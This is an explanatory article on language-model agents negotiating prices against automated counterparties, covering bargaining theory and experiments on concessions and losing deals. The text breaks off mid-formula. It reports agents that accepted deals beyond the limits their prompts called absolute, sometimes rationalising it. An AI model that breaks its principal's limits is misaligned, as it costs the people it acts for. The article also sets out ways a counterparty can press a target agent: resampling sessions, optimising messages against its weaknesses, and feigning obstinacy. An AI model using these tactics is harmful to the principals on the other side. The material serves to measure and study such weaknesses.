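# Automated counterparties that press language-model agents in bargaining

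## How language-model agents bargain, and what "tireless" means

In automated negotiation, computer programs bargain for people or firms. Researchers built such programs long before chatbots, but the early ones mostly exchanged numbers in a fixed format. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can haggle in ordinary sentences. It can plead, bluff, cite a rival's price or ask for free delivery. The program on the other side can do the same, and can keep pushing for as long as someone pays for the computing. The practical question is how often a language-model agent concedes under that pressure, and how much this costs the person it represents.

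### The agent, its instructions and its principal

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison writes that "an LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal," where LLM stands for large language model. A model alone only produces text. A tool is ordinary software that the model can trigger by writing a request in a set format, known as a tool call. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the standard loop. The model receives a task and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. It replies with tool calls, the software runs them and returns the results, and the model then either calls more tools or writes a final answer. A cap on the number of passes, ten in Yagubyan's set-up, keeps the loop from running forever.

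A bargaining agent needs few tools. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give each agent six: propose a price, accept or reject the other side's offer, send a message, look up past market prices, wait, and quit without a deal. They keep offers separate from messages because in free conversation "I might manage 45" could be an offer, a hint or a hypothetical, and nobody can compute a gain or a loss from it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, let their agents talk freely and use a second language model to read each round, pick out the latest price and judge whether the buyer has accepted.

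The system prompt instructs a general model to buy or sell on someone's behalf. Zhu, Sun and colleagues use a prompt with four parts: background (the product, its retail price, and the buyer's budget or the seller's wholesale cost), a goal, a constraint (accept only within budget, otherwise reject), and guidelines such as being concise and not revealing the budget. Bergemann and colleagues use a longer prompt, with a formula for the agent's gain, a procedure for checking each offer against the agent's limit, and advice about opening high and conceding in shrinking steps.

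In both set-ups, the limit is only a sentence in the prompt. If the agent accepts a price beyond it, the deal goes through and the experimenters record a violation. The simulation in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) instead has a check that ends a negotiation when the terms would leave either side worse off. A firm could add a similar check to its own agent with a few lines of code. This would block loss-making deals but not ones that are merely poor.

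The person or firm for whom an agent bargains is its principal. The term comes from the economics of delegation and the common law of agency, both of which Kolt (2026) applies to AI systems in *Governing AI Agents*. The traditional worry is that an agent has interests of its own, as when an estate agent settles early to collect the commission. A language-model agent collects no commission, but Bergemann and colleagues point to a different problem, which is that training rewards fluent and agreeable text and so prepares the agent poorly for holding out. Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses "principals" more broadly to include itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users, but for bargaining it is enough to use the word for the party whose money is at stake.

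The target agent is the language-model agent under pressure, whose concessions researchers measure. The counterparty is the automated buyer or seller it bargains with, which has the opposite interest. The counterparty can be a language model or something as simple as a ten-line script that answers every message with "too expensive, try again."

### A haggle in four rounds

Suppose a shop's agent is selling an office chair. If the chair does not sell, the shop can return it to the wholesaler for 40 dollars. The counterparty is a purchasing program for a firm that can buy an equally good chair elsewhere for 80 dollars. Neither side can see the other's figure. A round is one exchange of offers, and a session is the whole negotiation, from the first message to a deal, a refusal or a time limit.

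| Round | Shop's agent (target agent) | Purchasing program (counterparty) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks 90 | offers 30 |
| 2 | asks 75 | offers 42 |
| 3 | asks 65 | offers 50 |
| 4 | asks 58 | accepts |

The figures 40 and 80 are the two sides' reservation prices. A reservation price is the worst price at which a side still does as well as it would by walking away. It depends on that side's next best option, not on what the shop originally paid for the chair. Both sides gain at any price between 40 and 80. This range is the bargaining zone, which negotiation textbooks call the zone of possible agreement.

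Surplus is what a side gains compared with walking away. At a price of 58, the shop gains 58 − 40 = 18 and the buyer gains 80 − 58 = 22. These add up to 40 at any price, because the price cancels out of the sum. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) therefore measures the split separately, as the seller's surplus minus the buyer's. At price p, this difference is 2p − 120, which is −4 at 58 and zero at 60, the even split.

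The agent came down from 90 in steps of 15, 10 and 7 dollars. Each step was a concession, a move towards the other side's demand. Bergemann and colleagues express such steps as a share of the distance still left to the agent's own reservation price, which gives 15/50, 10/35 and 7/25, or roughly 30, 29 and 28 per cent. So the agent conceded at an almost steady rate, although the dollar amounts shrank. Conceding was reasonable, because the opening price of 90 was more than the buyer would ever pay, and an agent that refused to move would have sent the chair back to the wholesaler and forgone 18 dollars. An experiment that only counted concessions would therefore rate a competent negotiator as a weak one.

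In another version of the session, the purchasing program offers 36 dollars in every round, and the shop's agent accepts in the fourth. The shop is 4 dollars worse off than if it had returned the chair. This is a losing deal, meaning one that leaves the target agent's principal worse off than no deal. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, by Huang, Payne and colleagues, applies the same test to a market in coffee beans, where the seller values a bean at 4 dollars and the buyer at 8. A seller that accepts less than 4 dollars, or a buyer that pays more than 8, has taken a loss.

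If the chair sells for 41 dollars, the shop gains 1 dollar and the buyer gains 39. That is a very bad deal for the shop, but not a losing one. A counterparty can therefore take nearly all the surplus without the deal counting as a loss. Average prices, on the other hand, can hide a few sessions with ruinous losses among thousands of ordinary ones, so a study needs to report both the average price and the number of losing deals.

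Sometimes no price suits both sides. If the firm could find an equal chair elsewhere for 35, every price would hurt at least one side, and walking away would be the right result. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately include such cases in a third of their tournament's listings to distinguish agents that can refuse a deal from agents that accept any deal.

A spending limit can also differ from a reservation price. Zhu, Sun and colleagues give their buyers budgets, some 20 per cent above the retail price. If a buyer has a budget of 100 dollars and pays 90 for a chair worth 80 to it, it stays within budget but loses 10 dollars. The studies differ in whether they count going over budget or paying more than the item is worth as the failure.

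Price is also only the simplest thing to bargain over. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines negotiation as a search for an agreement that all parties prefer to walking away. When they bargain over several terms, the total surplus can grow. If delivery costs the shop 2 dollars and is worth 10 to the buyer, including it raises the total from 40 to 48. Free delivery then looks like a concession but may be a sensible trade. This is one reason so many experiments stick to price, where a gain for one side is a loss for the other.

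A session can also end in deadlock, when it reaches a set limit without agreement or refusal. Experimenters set that limit low. Huang and colleagues allow five turns, *PieArena* allows six rounds, Bergemann and colleagues ten, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues thirty. Thirty rounds of bargaining over a chair might exhaust a human buyer, but that is a short session for a program.

### How the model produces a reply

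A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the reply is complete.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token i a score z, the probability of that token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. In a simplified example, the shop's agent must answer an offer of 36 with a single token, "reject" or "accept", and the chances at temperature 1 are 97 and 3 per cent. At temperature 2 the chance of "accept" rises to about 15 per cent, and at one half it falls to about 0.1 per cent. Yagubyan notes that 1.0 is the default for most providers. The agent can therefore refuse an offer on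 Monday and accept the same offer on Tuesday, after the same conversation and with no change in the agent or its instructions.

Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the same prompt can produce different outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. Server traffic can therefore slightly change the tokens' scores. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text.

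The model retains nothing between replies. Anthropic's documentation, *Using the Messages API*, describes the service as stateless, so the developer sends the full conversation with each request. (A newer option, still in beta, lets the servers hold a conversation between requests, but only for five minutes after the last one.) OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Before every reply, the model therefore rereads the transcript, meaning the text of the session so far, starting with its instructions.

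A language-model agent does not tire as a negotiation goes on. A person in the fortieth round may be hungry, bored or late for a train. The model computes its fortieth reply with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) as its first, and the only difference is that its input is longer. The target agent is in this respect as tireless as the counterparty, which cannot wear it down as it might a person. If the agent gives way in round forty, either the longer transcript has changed the probabilities of its next tokens or, after many rounds of sampling, an unlikely token has come up.

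Persistence still costs money. OpenAI bills earlier tokens as input again with each request, even where its servers link the replies together. Suppose each round adds 200 tokens and the agent makes one request per round. Forty rounds produce a transcript of 8,000 tokens, but the model processes a total of 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 164,000 tokens. That costs about 33 cents at 2 dollars per million input tokens, the list price that Bergemann and colleagues give for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Doubling the rounds roughly quadruples the bill. The model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so a transcript that exceeds the limit has to lose some of its content.

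Thirty-three cents is still far less than an hour of a purchasing manager's time costs. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, observe that many of the costs of using a market are labour costs, which AI could lower, perhaps radically. A person haggling over a chair stops when saving another dollar isn't worth another ten minutes. A program reaches that point much later, and in bargaining theory the side that loses less by waiting has an advantage.

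A new session carries over nothing from the last one unless the developer supplies a memory. OpenAI offers stored conversations that persist across sessions, and a shop could keep its own log of who asked for what. Without some form of memory, the shop's agent has no record that it has already refused a buyer fifty times, though the buyer's program may have kept notes on every refusal.

### Four meanings of "tireless"

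People who worry about tireless counterparties usually picture one endless conversation, in which the purchasing program asks for 36, is refused, and asks again, forty times. Testing this means varying the number of rounds while holding the messages constant, which is hard because later rounds normally bring new offers and arguments. Sending the same sentence every time solves that problem, but each round still gives the agent another chance to accept. An agent with a fixed 1 per cent chance of accepting in any round will sometimes accept by round forty even though no pressure has built up. The useful measure is therefore the chance of acceptance in each round among sessions still open, which stays flat if repetition only adds chances to accept and climbs if the accumulated transcript makes the agent more likely to accept.

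A counterparty can also resample, which means opening many sessions with the same agent and keeping the most favourable result. The agent starts each session with no transcript of its earlier refusals, and even a rare lapse becomes likely over enough attempts. An experiment to test this repeats the same opening hundreds or thousands of times and examines the worst outcomes as well as the average. It must also specify whether the counterparty may walk away from unfavourable sessions, since resampling helps only if it can.

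A counterparty can also be tireless in preparation. An optimised counterparty has had its instructions or weights improved through repeated play against a target agent, so its messages are fitted to that agent's weaknesses. It may then need only one session of three rounds. A fair test starts with a search or training phase, then freezes the winning messages and tries them in fresh sessions. Without the fresh sessions, the result overstates the attacker's strength, because the best of ten thousand messages scored well partly by luck. The test also needs an unoptimised counterparty facing the same target agent, to show how much the optimisation added.

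Speed differs from the other properties because, when the two sides take turns, it doesn't change the words the model reads. Unless the transcript includes time stamps, the model cannot tell a reply that took a tenth of a second from one that took an hour. Faster messages matter when something outside the conversation depends on time, such as a deadline, a rival buyer, a price that goes out of date, or a human supervisor who must approve each deal and cannot keep up. An experiment to test the effect of speed would keep the messages the same and vary the delay or the deadline.

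A real counterparty could combine all of these, using speed to fit in more sessions and the sessions to find better messages. The defences are harder to combine. A buyer can get around a cap on rounds by opening a new session, and remembering past customers doesn't help against a message that works on first contact.

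## What bargaining theory predicts when a party never tires

Bargaining theory treats a party as patient if it loses little by waiting, whatever the reason, so the theory applies to programs as well as people. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) provides the standard model, in which two players divide a pie of size 1. One player proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. This can go on forever. In the sale of the office chair, the pie is the 40 dollars of surplus between the shop's reservation price of 40 dollars and the buyer's of 80.

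### What a turn of delay costs

A discount factor is the fraction of a gain's value that remains if the gain comes one turn later. A turn is one proposal and the response to it. To a shop with a discount factor of 0.9, 10 dollars next turn is worth 9 dollars now. The lost dollar may reflect interest, wages, or the risk that the talks break off.

Each player reasons back from the next proposal. Let d1 be the shop's discount factor and d2 the buyer's. Let x be the shop's share when the shop proposes, and y the shop's share when the buyer proposes. A proposing buyer needs to give the shop only as much as the shop could get by refusing and proposing x a turn later, so y = d1·x. A proposing shop leaves the buyer just enough in the same way, so 1 − x = d2·(1 − y). Putting the first equation into the second gives

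x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, prove that this is the only equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing at any point. They show that the highest and lowest shares the first proposer could get in any equilibrium both equal x.

If the shop proposes first, the formula gives these results for the chair:

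| Shop's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Shop's share of the surplus | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 61.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 92% | 76.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9% | 43.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 60.10 |

A shop that loses 1 per cent of a deal's value each turn takes nearly all the surplus from a buyer that loses 10 per cent. If those rates are reversed, the shop keeps 9 per cent of the surplus, even though it still proposes first. Two equally patient sides split the surplus almost evenly, and the first proposer's small advantage shrinks as both become more patient.

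In all four cases the parties agree on the first turn. The patient side never has to outlast the other, because both sides know each other's reservation prices and discount factors and can work out how waiting would end.

If the shop's language-model agent is just as patient as the purchasing program, the predicted price is about 60 dollars. So if such an agent steadily concedes in an experiment, the counterparty's patience alone cannot explain it.

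### When delay costs almost nothing

The even split requires that the parties lose something by waiting. If both discount factors are exactly 1, the formula becomes 0/0. Osborne and Rubinstein analyse a simpler game in which only one player makes proposals and neither loses anything by waiting. They find that any division of the pie can be an equilibrium, and so can endless disagreement. Theory of this kind may therefore predict very little about two programs that lose nothing by waiting.

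The form of the cost also matters. Tokens cost a fixed sum per turn, whatever the size of the pie. Rubinstein proves that with fixed costs, a first proposer with the lower cost gets the entire pie. A shop that proposes first and pays half a cent per turn would get all 40 dollars against a buyer that pays one cent. I find it hard to believe that half a cent would decide a real negotiation, and I would be just as wary of any other exact prediction for parties whose costs are this small.

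Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, note that when offers come quickly, shares in the alternating-offers model also depend on how long each side takes to counter after refusing. If both sides discount delay at the same hourly rate, a purchasing program that counters in one second would get about 90 per cent of the surplus from a shop that takes nine. The shop's threat to refuse is weaker because its refusal delays a deal by nine seconds, compared with one second for the program's. Abreu and Gul object that such a minor feature should not determine the whole outcome.

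The rules of a session can matter more than patience. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if the number of turns is fixed and delay causes no loss, whoever makes the last proposal gets everything. The last proposer can refuse every earlier offer, then leave the other side to choose between a tiny share and nothing. Experimenters usually cap the number of turns between language models, so the order of speaking could affect their results even if neither agent is impatient. If only one side may propose and delay does cause losses, that side also gets everything, however impatient it is. An agent that only accepts or refuses offers starts from a weak position.

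People do not bargain this way. Osborne and Rubinstein report that in experiments where one person makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, many outcomes are close to an even split or a split of two thirds to one third. Many responders would rather get nothing than accept an insulting offer.

### Conceding by the clock

A real bargainer rarely knows the other side's limit or discount factor, so engineers gave early negotiating programs simpler rules. In 1998 Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, described a set of them, with a British Telecom process for quoting prices to customers as their example. In one family of rules, the agent's offer depends only on how much time has passed. For a shop that opens at 90 dollars and has a reservation price of 40, a simplified version is

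ask(t) = 90 − 50 × (t/T)^(1/β),

where t is the current round, T is the deadline and β sets the shape of the curve. (The original also has a constant for the opening offer and an exponential variant. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, use the simplified curve in a system for haggling over freight rates.)

With β below 1 the agent holds firm until late, which Faratin and colleagues call Boulware. With β above 1 it yields early, and they call it a Conceder. At round five of a ten-round deadline, a shop with β at 0.2 has conceded a fraction of (1/2)^5, or about 3 per cent, and still asks 88.44. With β at 5 it has conceded (1/2)^(1/5), or 87 per cent, and asks 46.47. A linear agent, with β at 1, asks 65.

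Suppose the yielding shop now faces a firm purchasing program, which climbs from 30 to 80 dollars with β at 0.2. Each side accepts once the other's offer is at least as good as the one it is about to make. In round seven the shop asks 43.44 and the program offers 38.40. In round eight the shop asks 42.18, and the program accepts because its next offer would have been 46.38. The shop gains 2.18 of the 40 dollars available, although both sides had the same deadline and the same gap between opening price and limit.

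A counterparty can do better still by making the same low offer, say 41 dollars, in every round. The shop's rule will lower its price to 40 in round ten whatever happens, so the shop accepts 41 in round nine. This is true with β at 5, 1 or 0.2, because every curve ends at the reservation price. Holding firm in earlier rounds gains the shop nothing against a party that can wait until round nine. The rule does at least keep the shop from selling below 40.

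Faratin and colleagues also describe imitative rules, which protect an agent from this kind of exploitation by matching the other side's concessions. An agent following such a rule would not move if the other side's offer stayed at 41, so the two could deadlock.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Faratin and colleagues ran nine families of bargaining rules against one another in two hundred randomly generated settings with long deadlines, and expected the firm agents to do best. Firm agents earned a lot from the deals they made but closed far fewer of them. Roughly linear agents earned the most overall, and conceders did worst. When the experimenters taxed every message, the firm agents fell behind even the conceders because they sent the most messages. Such a tax hardly affects a language-model counterparty, which spends only 33 cents on forty rounds.

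### A reputation for never yielding

A party can also gain because the other side suspects that it cannot yield. Abreu and Gul add to the alternating-offers model a small chance that a player is obstinate, always demanding the same share and refusing anything less. A flexible player can imitate an obstinate one, and every refusal makes the imitation more convincing, so a slight initial suspicion can grow into near certainty.

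The game theorist Roger Myerson analyzed bargaining in which everyone knows that one side is flexible, while the other may be obstinate. If offers are frequent, the flexible side gives in almost at once. Waiting would help only if the other side were about to show that it was flexible too, and the other side has no reason to do that when it can get its full demand by holding out. The result holds however small the initial suspicion of obstinacy is, and small differences in patience don't change it.

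Automated bargaining could easily produce this imbalance. A script that repeats one price really is obstinate, and a language model can pass for one by doing the same. If the shop's agent runs on a widely available model, the buyer can also study beforehand how readily it concedes.

When each side suspects that the other may be obstinate, they fight a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other concedes first. Suppose the shop and the buyer are equally impatient and each demands 70 per cent of the surplus, so the shop holds at 68 dollars and the buyer at 52. The shop thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the buyer is obstinate, and the buyer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the shop is.

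As the standoff continues, each flexible side gives in at a steady rate, just fast enough to leave the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. Both sides must become certain at the same moment that they face an obstinate opponent. If the shop were going to become certain first, it would give in at that point, so the buyer would stop conceding shortly beforehand and wait for the shop to give in. Because the shop starts out less believable, it must concede immediately with a probability of 90 per cent. If it does not concede, the buyer raises its estimate that the shop is obstinate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, which makes the two sides equally believable.

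A flexible shop can then expect to gain 12 dollars, and a flexible buyer 26.40 dollars. With the same patience and no suspicion, each would gain about 20 dollars, so the difference comes entirely from what each side believes about the other.

Abreu and Gul give a general measure of weakness. For side i, facing side j, it is

T_i = −ln(z_i) / λ_i, with λ_i = r_j·(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1).

Here z_i is the chance that side i is obstinate, a_i and a_j are the shares the two sides demand, and r_j is the other side's rate of impatience. Only the side with the larger T might concede at the start. A side is therefore stronger when the other side is impatient or believes it to be obstinate, and weaker when it demands more. Reply speed does not affect the result, provided both sides can make offers often.

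If both sides are equally likely to be obstinate, neither concedes at the start. If each side demands 70 per cent of the surplus, a flexible side can expect only 30 per cent, and delay destroys at least the remaining 40 per cent. Two programs that both pose as immovable can leave both principals worse off than a quick even split would. If players can choose among many possible demands, the delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero, and the division again depends on relative patience.

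In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory experiment and found that subjects imitated the obstinate types.

A buyer's reputation for stubbornness can make 43 dollars the best price available to the shop, but it cannot explain why the shop would accept a losing deal. The shop can return the chair to the wholesaler for 40 dollars, so a rational shop will do that if it is convinced the buyer will never pay more than 36. The more convinced it is, the sooner it should stop bargaining.

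### Where language models depart from the theory

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, compared these predictions with the behaviour of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is now several generations old. One copy of the model played the seller and another the buyer, and the seller always spoke first.

In the first sessions, neither agent knew the other's limit. The seller's cost and the buyer's value each ranged from $1,000 to $1,900 in steps of $100, with ten sessions for each of the hundred combinations. When the cost was above the value, no price could suit both sides, yet the agents still made a deal in about 5 per cent of those sessions, so at least one side must have broken its own limit each time. With a cost of $1,900 and a value of $1,800, they made a deal in four sessions out of ten.

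This happened even though the prompt repeatedly described the limit as absolute. With earlier prompts, the agents had sometimes treated the limit as a target. An agent that accepted a price beyond its limit might explain that the price was "close to the maximum acceptable price." Deng and colleagues observe that such lapses often followed intense negotiation, but they did not vary the length of the sessions, so we cannot tell from their data whether the haggling caused the lapses.

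The agents also made the opposite mistake of rejecting profitable offers. In one session, a seller whose minimum was 1,000 dollars turned down 1,050 and got no deal. About 8 per cent of sessions in which a worthwhile price existed ended without agreement.

Bargaining theory also takes each side's preferences as fixed. To measure how patient the model was, Deng and colleagues told both agents each other's limits, kept the seller's cost at 1,000 and raised the buyer's value step by step to 2,900. Once the value reached 2,000, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant, as Rubinstein's formula requires. That share was about 63 per cent when the prompts told both agents to be patient and 78 per cent when they described both as busy and keen to close quickly. For two equally patient sides, the formula sets the seller's share at 1/(1 + d), where d is the discount factor, so d was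 about 0.59 with the patient prompts and 0.28 with the busy ones.

Delay carried no penalty in the experiment, yet the "patient" agents bargained as if each turn destroyed 41 per cent of the surplus. If a shop's agent really had a discount factor of 0.59 and faced a purchasing program with a factor of 0.99, the shop would keep only 2.4 per cent of the surplus even when it proposed first, which is less than a dollar on the chair. Such impatience would be enough to make a target agent lose ground, even though it never tires.

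I would not put much weight on the exact numbers. The calculation assumes that the seller's advantage comes from impatience, but a high opening price or a general bias towards sellers could produce the same split. The "busy" prompt also told the agents to accept a slightly worse price, so it instructed them to concede as well as describing them as impatient. I am more confident in the finding that a small change to the prompt moved the split by 15 percentage points.

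The reputational argument also requires an agent to draw correct conclusions about the other side. When Deng and colleagues gave only the buyer the seller's limit, with both agents prompted to be busy, the seller's advantage disappeared. So the model could use a figure in its prompt, but the experiment did not test whether it could tell from a series of refusals if a counterparty is truly obstinate.

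Osborne and Rubinstein also assume that bargainers care about the agreement and perhaps its date, but not about the offers that led to it. A language model computes each reply from the transcript, which consists largely of those offers. Forty refusals could therefore change its answer even if they carried no information about the buyer. A rational agent may also concede after forty refusals, because they suggest the buyer is obstinate, so a late concession is not in itself a sign of failure. An experimenter can separate these explanations by having the buyer repeat a price below the target agent's reservation price. No belief about the buyer would justify accepting that price, so a rising acceptance rate would suggest that the repeated offers in the transcript were themselves changing the agent's answer.

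## Controlled two-party experiments: how often agents give ground

Several experiments fix both sides' reservation prices, let two language models bargain, and compare the results with a theoretical solution or with what people do. Deng and colleagues' 2024 test of Gemini was an early example. Later experiments use more sessions and newer models, but most don't instruct the counterparty to press the agent. They mainly show how readily an agent concedes in ordinary bargaining, and the effect of pressure has to be judged against that baseline.

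### A contract with hidden demand

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 bargaining sessions between language models. A seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The two bargain over a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that high and low demand are equally likely.

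Actual demand varies around these averages, with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the buyer earns nothing from unsold stock. A high-demand buyer that orders 80 units can expect to sell about 76 of them, for 4,561 dollars. The seller spends 2,400 dollars making the 80 units. The bargaining zone lies between those two figures, so the surplus is 2,161 dollars. With low demand, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is 961 dollars.

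A high-demand buyer has a reason to pretend that demand is low, because the seller might then accept a smaller payment. The benchmark accounts for this by using a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly as offers arrive. Liang and Xu base the benchmark on a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu. In this equilibrium, a buyer that proposes first gets a deal in the first turn. If the seller proposes first, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Reaching a deal takes 1.25 turns on average.

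The main experiment had 16 conditions, combining two levels of demand, two orders of speaking and four pairs of discount factors. Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against a copy of itself 15 times per condition, for 2,160 sessions in all. If the two sides had no deal after ten turns, both got nothing. The prompts gave the agents the profit formulas and both discount factors, told them to maximise their own discounted profit, and barred them from accepting a loss. The prompts did not tell either side to repeat its demands or wear the other down.

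### What the missing surplus means

The agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of sessions, after an average of 2.98 turns. Before discounting, they realised 95.4 per cent of the largest possible surplus. After discounting, they realised only 66.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent for the benchmark. The benchmark figure ranged from 92.8 to 100 per cent across conditions.

Most of that gap comes from delay. At a discount factor of 0.4, a profit of $1,000 agreed in the third turn counts as $160. The agents lost between 21 and 34 percentage points of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the discount factors. Badly chosen quantities, failed sessions and loss-making deals together accounted for only 4.6 points.

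The low efficiency score suggests, if anything, that the agents held out longer than they needed to. It does not show that one agent gave ground to the other, because neither side receives the surplus lost to delay. A buyer that immediately accepted a sensible quantity at any price would help produce a very high score, since the payment only moves money between the two sides.

The penalty for delay was also artificial. Turns between programs take seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted score as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses. In one variant, they removed discounting from the prompts. Sessions then lasted 4.02 turns on average, up from 3.39 in the comparable sessions, and undiscounted efficiency did not detectably change.

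### Losing deals without pressure

The agents made 138 losing deals, about 6.5 per cent of all agreements, although their prompts forbade it. Nearly all involved the three weakest models, which Liang and Xu class as baseline. The rate was 19.2 per cent for these models, 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and zero for the three flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had the highest rate, at 36.2 per cent.

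In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. A buyer can easily make this mistake by not accounting for unsold stock. It would then value 80 units at 80 × 60 = 4,800 dollars, so paying 4,700 would look like a profit of 100, but it can expect to earn only 4,561 dollars, an expected loss of 139. The seller only has to multiply its unit cost by the quantity, and sellers accepted far fewer losing deals. Liang and Xu add that the outcome would look the same if an agent had skipped the check or disobeyed the instruction.

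GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B had the highest rates and were the only models in the group not trained to reason, that is, to write out intermediate working before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model that does reason, had a rate of 2.9 per cent. But the two models without reasoning were also the oldest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements.

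The counterparty in these sessions was a copy of the same model making ordinary offers, so the losing deals are not evidence that pressure works. But an agent that misjudges a third of its contracts might give a persistent buyer or seller many chances to exploit its errors. Liang and Xu suggest that later work measure whether errors become more frequent as a session goes on.

The flagships made no losing deals in 720 sessions. If those sessions were independent, the true rate of losing deals could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. Liang and Xu also ran 1,440 sessions in which flagships from different companies bargained with each other, and three ended in losing deals, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

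### Why agreement rates and average prices can mislead

When the flagships bargained against copies of themselves, they had the same agreement rate and the same number of losing deals, but they divided the surplus very differently:

| Model on both sides | Sessions with a deal | Losing deals | Possible surplus realised, before discounting | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0 | 98.2% | 37.9% |
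| Gemini-3-Pro | 100% | 0 | 99.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 0 | 98.7% | 91.4% |

A Qwen3-Max seller closed every deal and never took a loss, but it kept less than 9 per cent of the surplus. The seller was at least as patient as the buyer in three of the four pairs of discount factors, so differences in patience cannot justify such a small share.

An agent capitulates when pressure makes it concede more than its own interests justify. Agreement rates cannot detect this, because an agent that accepts every offer and one that negotiates a fair price in every session both have a rate of 100 per cent. An agent that walks away from bad offers has a lower rate, even though walking away may be the right decision.

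Average prices can also hide one-sided deals. Suppose the shop sells half its office chairs for 40 dollars and half for 80. The average is 60 dollars, the even split, although one side gained nothing in every sale. Similarly, buyers in the supply-chain experiment got 53.5 per cent of the surplus on average, but the average was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models.

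To show that pressure caused a lopsided average result, an experimenter has to run the same agent against a counterparty that presses and another that doesn't, keeping the reservation prices the same. Otherwise, the agent may have done badly because it opened too low, miscalculated what the goods were worth, or revealed its limit before the other side pushed.

### How much depends on the opponent

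Liang and Xu's sessions between different models partly fill this gap, because the target agent stays the same while the counterparty changes. Gemini-3-Pro was the most aggressive of the three flagships, claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus in its first offers. As a buyer facing Qwen3-Max sellers, it took 79 per cent, while GPT-5.2 took 66 per cent. Hard opening offers may have helped, although the two buyers also differed in other ways.

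However, Qwen3-Max sellers gave up even more, 91 per cent, to Qwen3-Max buyers. Those buyers took only 61 per cent from Gemini-3-Pro and about 59 per cent from GPT-5.2, so the Qwen3-Max sellers' weakness depended on the pairing, and aggressive bargaining alone cannot explain it.

The pattern is simpler when both models come from the same company, with the stronger model getting better terms. When GPT-5-mini sold to a copy of itself, the buyer got 41.9 per cent of the surplus. When it sold to the stronger GPT-5.2, the buyer got 52.3 per cent. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.2 held out slightly longer as the seller and earned an average of 931 dollars, compared with 680 for GPT-5-mini. All of these mixed sessions ended in a deal, so a firm that tracked only its agreement rate would not notice what the weaker agent was costing it.

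Persuasive language accounts for little of this pattern. In another variant, the agents exchanged only numbers and decisions to accept or reject. They agreed in 96.4 per cent of sessions, and the differences between the companies' models remained. Results for some individual models did change, though. For example, GPT-5-mini buyers increased their share from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent.

The agents also made limited use of strong positions. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the buyer's benchmark share of the surplus was about 13 per cent, but buyers got 40 per cent. When the buyer was the more patient side, the benchmark share was 91 per cent and buyers got 71. Liang and Xu describe patience as the strongest influence on the split, responsible for 90 per cent of the variation that their main design explains, but that design explains only about 15 per cent of the total. A counterparty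 that followed the theory more closely might take considerably more than these agents took from each other.

### Following the offers within a session

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, studied the sequence of offers as well as the final price. Their agents bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller's reservation price was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000, so the surplus was $10,000. Each of four small OpenAI models bargained with copies of itself 100 times. The human results came from an earlier experiment in which people bargained with each other over the same house.

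To each side's offers, Shah and colleagues fitted the curve

y(x) = d + b·tanh(a·x − c),

where x is the turn and y is the offer. The function tanh has an S shape and runs from −1 to 1. The parameter d is the centre of the curve, which the paper uses as its measure of anchoring. The full curve covers a range of 2b, a sets how quickly the offers move, and c shifts the steep part earlier or later.

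The paper defines two further measures. Burstiness is the product of a and b, ignoring the direction of movement, after rescaling each to lie between 0 and 1. It is high when an agent makes a large concession quickly. The Concession-Rigidity Index is

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a|·T),

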